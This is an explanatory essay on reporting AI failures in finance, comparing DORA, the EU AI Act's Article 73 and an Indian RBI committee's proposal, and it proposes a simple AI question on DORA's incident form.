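The amendment leaves some doubt about when the reporting duty in Article 73 begins. According to the text on EUR-Lex, it postpones three sections of the act's third chapter, and the reporting duty is in a different chapter. A strict reader could therefore argue that the duty began in August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, so the duty probably has little effect on credit models before December 2027.

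The EU AI Act generally exempts systems already in use when its high-risk rules take effect, until their design changes significantly. A credit model released in November 2027 could therefore stay outside those rules for years. It is unclear whether yearly retraining on new data counts as a significant change, although it can easily introduce a new bias.

### The first year of DORA reports

Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents for 2025, according to the *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) by the European Supervisory Authorities, the three EU bodies for banking, insurance and securities markets. The figure excludes about 15% of the year's notified incidents, for which firms had not sent a final report by early February 2026.

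System failures were the most common type of incident, at 51%, while 10% of incidents involved cybersecurity. Firms could choose more than one type. Nearly 60% of incidents affected fewer than 1,000 clients, if any. The authorities suggest that fast detection and containment may have limited the harm, though incidents that were small from the start can also meet the reporting thresholds.

The form provides five broad root causes, none specific to AI: malicious actions, process failure, system failure, human error and external events. A firm could report the faulty credit model as a system failure, a process failure or a human error, so the published figures cannot show how many of the 3,383 incidents AI caused.

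Firms also complete even simple fields inconsistently. Almost 40% of incidents had no reported cost, although firms should include the cost of staff time spent handling an incident. Some firms entered dates in fields meant for amounts of money. One firm applied the thresholds differently from all the others for so long that it inflated its sector's total.

### DORA's rules for suppliers

Failures at other companies caused 29% of the major incidents. One fault at a shared supplier can produce dozens of reports, because every affected firm must file its own. A supplier may send the reports on its customers' behalf, but each firm remains responsible for its own report.

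DORA also requires many of the contract terms that a bank would otherwise have to negotiate. Every technology contract must state where the supplier processes data, how the bank gets its data back and when the bank can end the contract. The supplier must help with incidents at no extra cost or at a price agreed in advance. Contracts for services that support a critical or important function must also let the bank and its supervisor inspect the supplier, require the supplier to report problems that could materially affect the service, and provide a transition period when the contract ends.

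Firms keep a register of all these contracts, which would help a bank quickly identify the services that depend on a supplier that has just reported an intrusion. But the rules cover only services provided "on an ongoing basis". A model that a bank rents through the internet qualifies. A free model that an employee downloaded once from Hugging Face probably does not, so it might be missing from the register even if the bank uses it to sort every complaint it receives. To keep track of such models, the bank needs its own inventory of components.

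The European Supervisory Authorities can designate suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models. The list covers many AI services indirectly, because banks often use models through these clouds.

### The European Central Bank's demands in 2026

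The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the eurozone's largest banks, was more concerned in 2026 with attackers who use AI than with failures of banks' own models. In late May, it told banks to fix technology weaknesses faster because AI leaves them less time, according to *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026). US regulators had then set no formal expectations on this.

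In July, the ECB went further and ordered banks to fix gaps in their defences against AI-related cyber risk by 31 October (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*). The order covers the European units of JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, so it also applies to groups whose home regulators had made no such demand.

The ECB keeps its findings on individual banks confidential, so outsiders may never learn which met the deadline. DORA's figures for 2026 will be only a weak guide, because a fall in reported attacks could mean either better defences or more missed intrusions.

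A short deadline for repairs also creates risk. Suppose a bank normally tests a software fix for ten days, but attackers using AI can exploit the flaw within two. Finishing the tests would leave the bank exposed for eight days. Installing the fix untested could cause an outage, and system failures were far more common than cyberattacks in the 2025 reports. The bank can reduce both risks by installing the fix on a few machines first and blocking outside access to the rest until they have the fix.

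### The Indian committee's proposal

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, set up a committee on AI in December 2024. The committee's August 2025 report made 26 recommendations, including that financial regulators create a dedicated system for reporting AI incidents, covering the firms they regulate and financial technology companies.

Under this approach, the AI failure itself would be the reason for the report. A biased credit model or a chatbot that gave customers false information could be reportable even if it never went offline. The committee attached a sample form that covers the AI application, the incident, its effects and the firm's response. For the biased model, a lender might enter the version, the nine months it ran, the estimated 1,500 wrong rejections, the old lending data that caused them and the date the lender began reconsidering the applications.

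| | DORA | AI Act, Article 73 | RBI committee's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for a report | A major technology incident | For financial firms, harm to fundamental rights from a high-risk system | An AI incident |
| Who reports | The financial firm | The provider of the system | Regulated firms and financial technology companies |
| First deadline | Four hours after classification, and 24 hours after awareness | Two to 15 days | Prompt reporting, with no fixed number of hours |
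| Income error that closes the loan page | Yes, if it passes two thresholds | Probably not | Yes |
| Bias learned from old data | Doubtful | Yes, once the duty applies | Yes |

The committee wanted supervisors to be tolerant of firms that report in good faith. A firm would still have to compensate customers for their losses, but supervisors would be lenient about a first or one-off failure if the firm had proper safeguards, such as audits, adversarial testing and incident reporting. A firm would lose this leniency if it repeated the failure, was grossly negligent or did not fix a known problem. Two Sigma and Merrill Lynch would probably not have qualified, because both left known weaknesses in place for years.

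"First" would need a careful definition. If supervisors treated each model's first failure leniently, a bank with 40 models could have 40 failures before they acted more strictly. Counting failures by root cause, as DORA does for recurring incidents, would prevent this. If two models failed because nobody had checked their income data, the second failure would count as a repeat.

Many firms would need better monitoring before they could report AI failures reliably. The committee reported a survey of 612 regulated firms, of which about a fifth were using or developing AI. Only about a fifth of those firms monitored their models for drift, and about one in seven monitored performance in real time. A firm that does neither will detect few of its AI incidents, so it will have few to report.

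The committee could only advise, so lenders have no duty to file the form unless the RBI issues a direction requiring it. The RBI had not done so by the end of 2025. In November 2025, India's government published non-binding general AI guidelines that proposed a national database of AI incidents.

Indian banks have older reporting duties that cover some AI incidents. They must report cyber incidents to the RBI within two to six hours. Since 2022, organisations in India have also had to report certain incidents, including attacks on AI systems, to the national computer emergency response team within six hours. Neither duty clearly covers discrimination by a model that nobody has attacked.

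### The case for separate AI reports

#### Shared learning

A rare fault looks like bad luck to a single bank. Suppose an error in a widely used model affects each bank about once every two years. If 200 banks report it each time, the supervisor receives about 100 reports a year and can warn other banks and ask the supplier to fix it. The supervisor can see this pattern only if the reports name the model.

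After a firm files a report, DORA allows supervisors to send it anonymised information about similar threats. DORA also lets firms voluntarily report serious cyber threats before any harm occurs, but it has no equivalent option for AI near misses, such as a mistake about applicants' income that a bank catches before rejecting anyone.

#### Failures without outages

Research on reporting thresholds supports the concern about models that fail without breaking down. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) built a test with eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and applied it to ten real incidents and variations on them. The test worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as a cyberattack, but did not work as well for harms that build up from many small events.

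They then identified four weaknesses in current rules, including the AI Act and a 2025 California law on the most advanced AI models:

- Some rules require proof of harm, even for dangers that authorities need to know about beforehand.
- Most rules assess each incident alone, so many small harms with one cause never reach the threshold.
- Some thresholds are too vague to apply, such as a breach of any law protecting fundamental rights, and others are too high, such as California's $1 billion in damage.
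- All the rules look for an event with a beginning and an end, which an ongoing harm may not have.

DORA does better on the second and third points because firms must combine related incidents and can measure most of its thresholds. But the biased credit model shows the fourth weakness, since no day in its nine months was worse than any other.

For ongoing harms, Gomez and colleagues propose reporting an abnormal change in the rate or severity of a harm instead of waiting for a single event. Banks already monitor fraud losses this way. A lender could measure the gap in approval rates between men and women with similar finances and report any gap above a fixed limit.

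The tolerance has to allow for chance. If *n* men and *n* women apply and the true approval rate for both is *p*, the typical random gap between them is:

√(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 1,000 applicants in each group and an approval rate of 60%, the standard error of the gap in approval rates is about 2.2 percentage points. A gap of more than 4.3 points would arise by chance only about one month in 20, so a tolerance of five points would produce few false alarms, and the 15-point gap in the example would show up in the first month. With only 100 applicants in each group, chance alone could often produce a gap of more than ten points, so a small lender would have to combine several months of data. Lenders often don't record applicants' ethnicity, so they can't measure every gap that matters.

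The study provides limited evidence about financial rules because none of its ten incidents came from finance, and the researchers both designed the test and judged how well it worked. Its strongest contribution is the list of weaknesses, which anyone can check against the laws.

### The case against

#### Duplication

DORA was meant partly to remove overlapping reports, according to the recitals reproduced in Springlex's *Article 19 Reporting of major ICT-related incidents* (2022). A separate AI report would bring back some of that overlap. If an AI assistant leaks customers' data, an EU bank may already have to report the leak to its financial supervisor under DORA and, within 72 hours, to the data protection authority. If the bank belongs to a listed US company, the parent may also have to tell investors. Each extra report takes time from the people trying to contain the leak.

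In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for several kinds of incident report. Banks would have fewer websites to use, but they would still have to apply several definitions and deadlines to the same event.

#### Unclear definitions

Banks would also have to decide which failures are AI incidents. In the income example, the model worked correctly, but ordinary software sent it the wrong number. One bank might call this an AI incident and another a data error. If firms sometimes enter a date instead of an amount in euros despite detailed instructions, they are unlikely to answer a vaguer question consistently.

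Differences in reporting could also mislead people. A bank that monitors its models closely and reports 30 small failures may look worse than a bank that doesn't check for failures and reports none. The European Supervisory Authorities warn against treating the number of incidents as a measure of risk, but newspapers and customers may do so anyway if the figures for individual banks become public.

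#### Fear of penalties

A supervisor could use a firm's report as evidence against it. A bank that expects a fine may therefore describe a failure vaguely, decide that it falls just below a reporting threshold or avoid testing for bias. The Indian committee's leniency addresses this problem, and experience in aviation suggests that it can work. In the US, pilots who unintentionally break a rule can generally avoid a penalty if they report it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

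Unlike a pilot, who is often on the plane that a mistake endangers, a bank can profit from a faulty model while its customers bear the loss. Leniency should therefore apply only to the penalty, and the bank should still have to find and compensate everyone the model harmed.

### A smaller change to the existing form

The EU could get much of the benefit without a separate report by adding a question to DORA's form about whether an AI system caused or contributed to the incident. Gomez and colleagues attach a level of confidence to the same question in their own test. A bank could similarly answer "yes", "possibly" or "no", and revise its answer in the final report. If it answered "yes" or "possibly", it would add the model's name, version and supplier. This would take a few minutes and let supervisors find incidents involving the same model.

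The question would not capture biased models or near misses, because these may not lead to a DORA report. A confidential channel with longer deadlines would suit them better, since a bank needs weeks to analyse a bias and a report within four hours would help nobody. The financial supervisor could run the channel and pass on cases that fall under the AI Act, so that the bank reports only once.

Supervisors can test the new question before they make it compulsory. They could give 20 banks the same ten invented incidents, including the income error, and compare the answers. If the banks split evenly on whether AI contributed to the income error, the form needs a clearer definition and a worked example.
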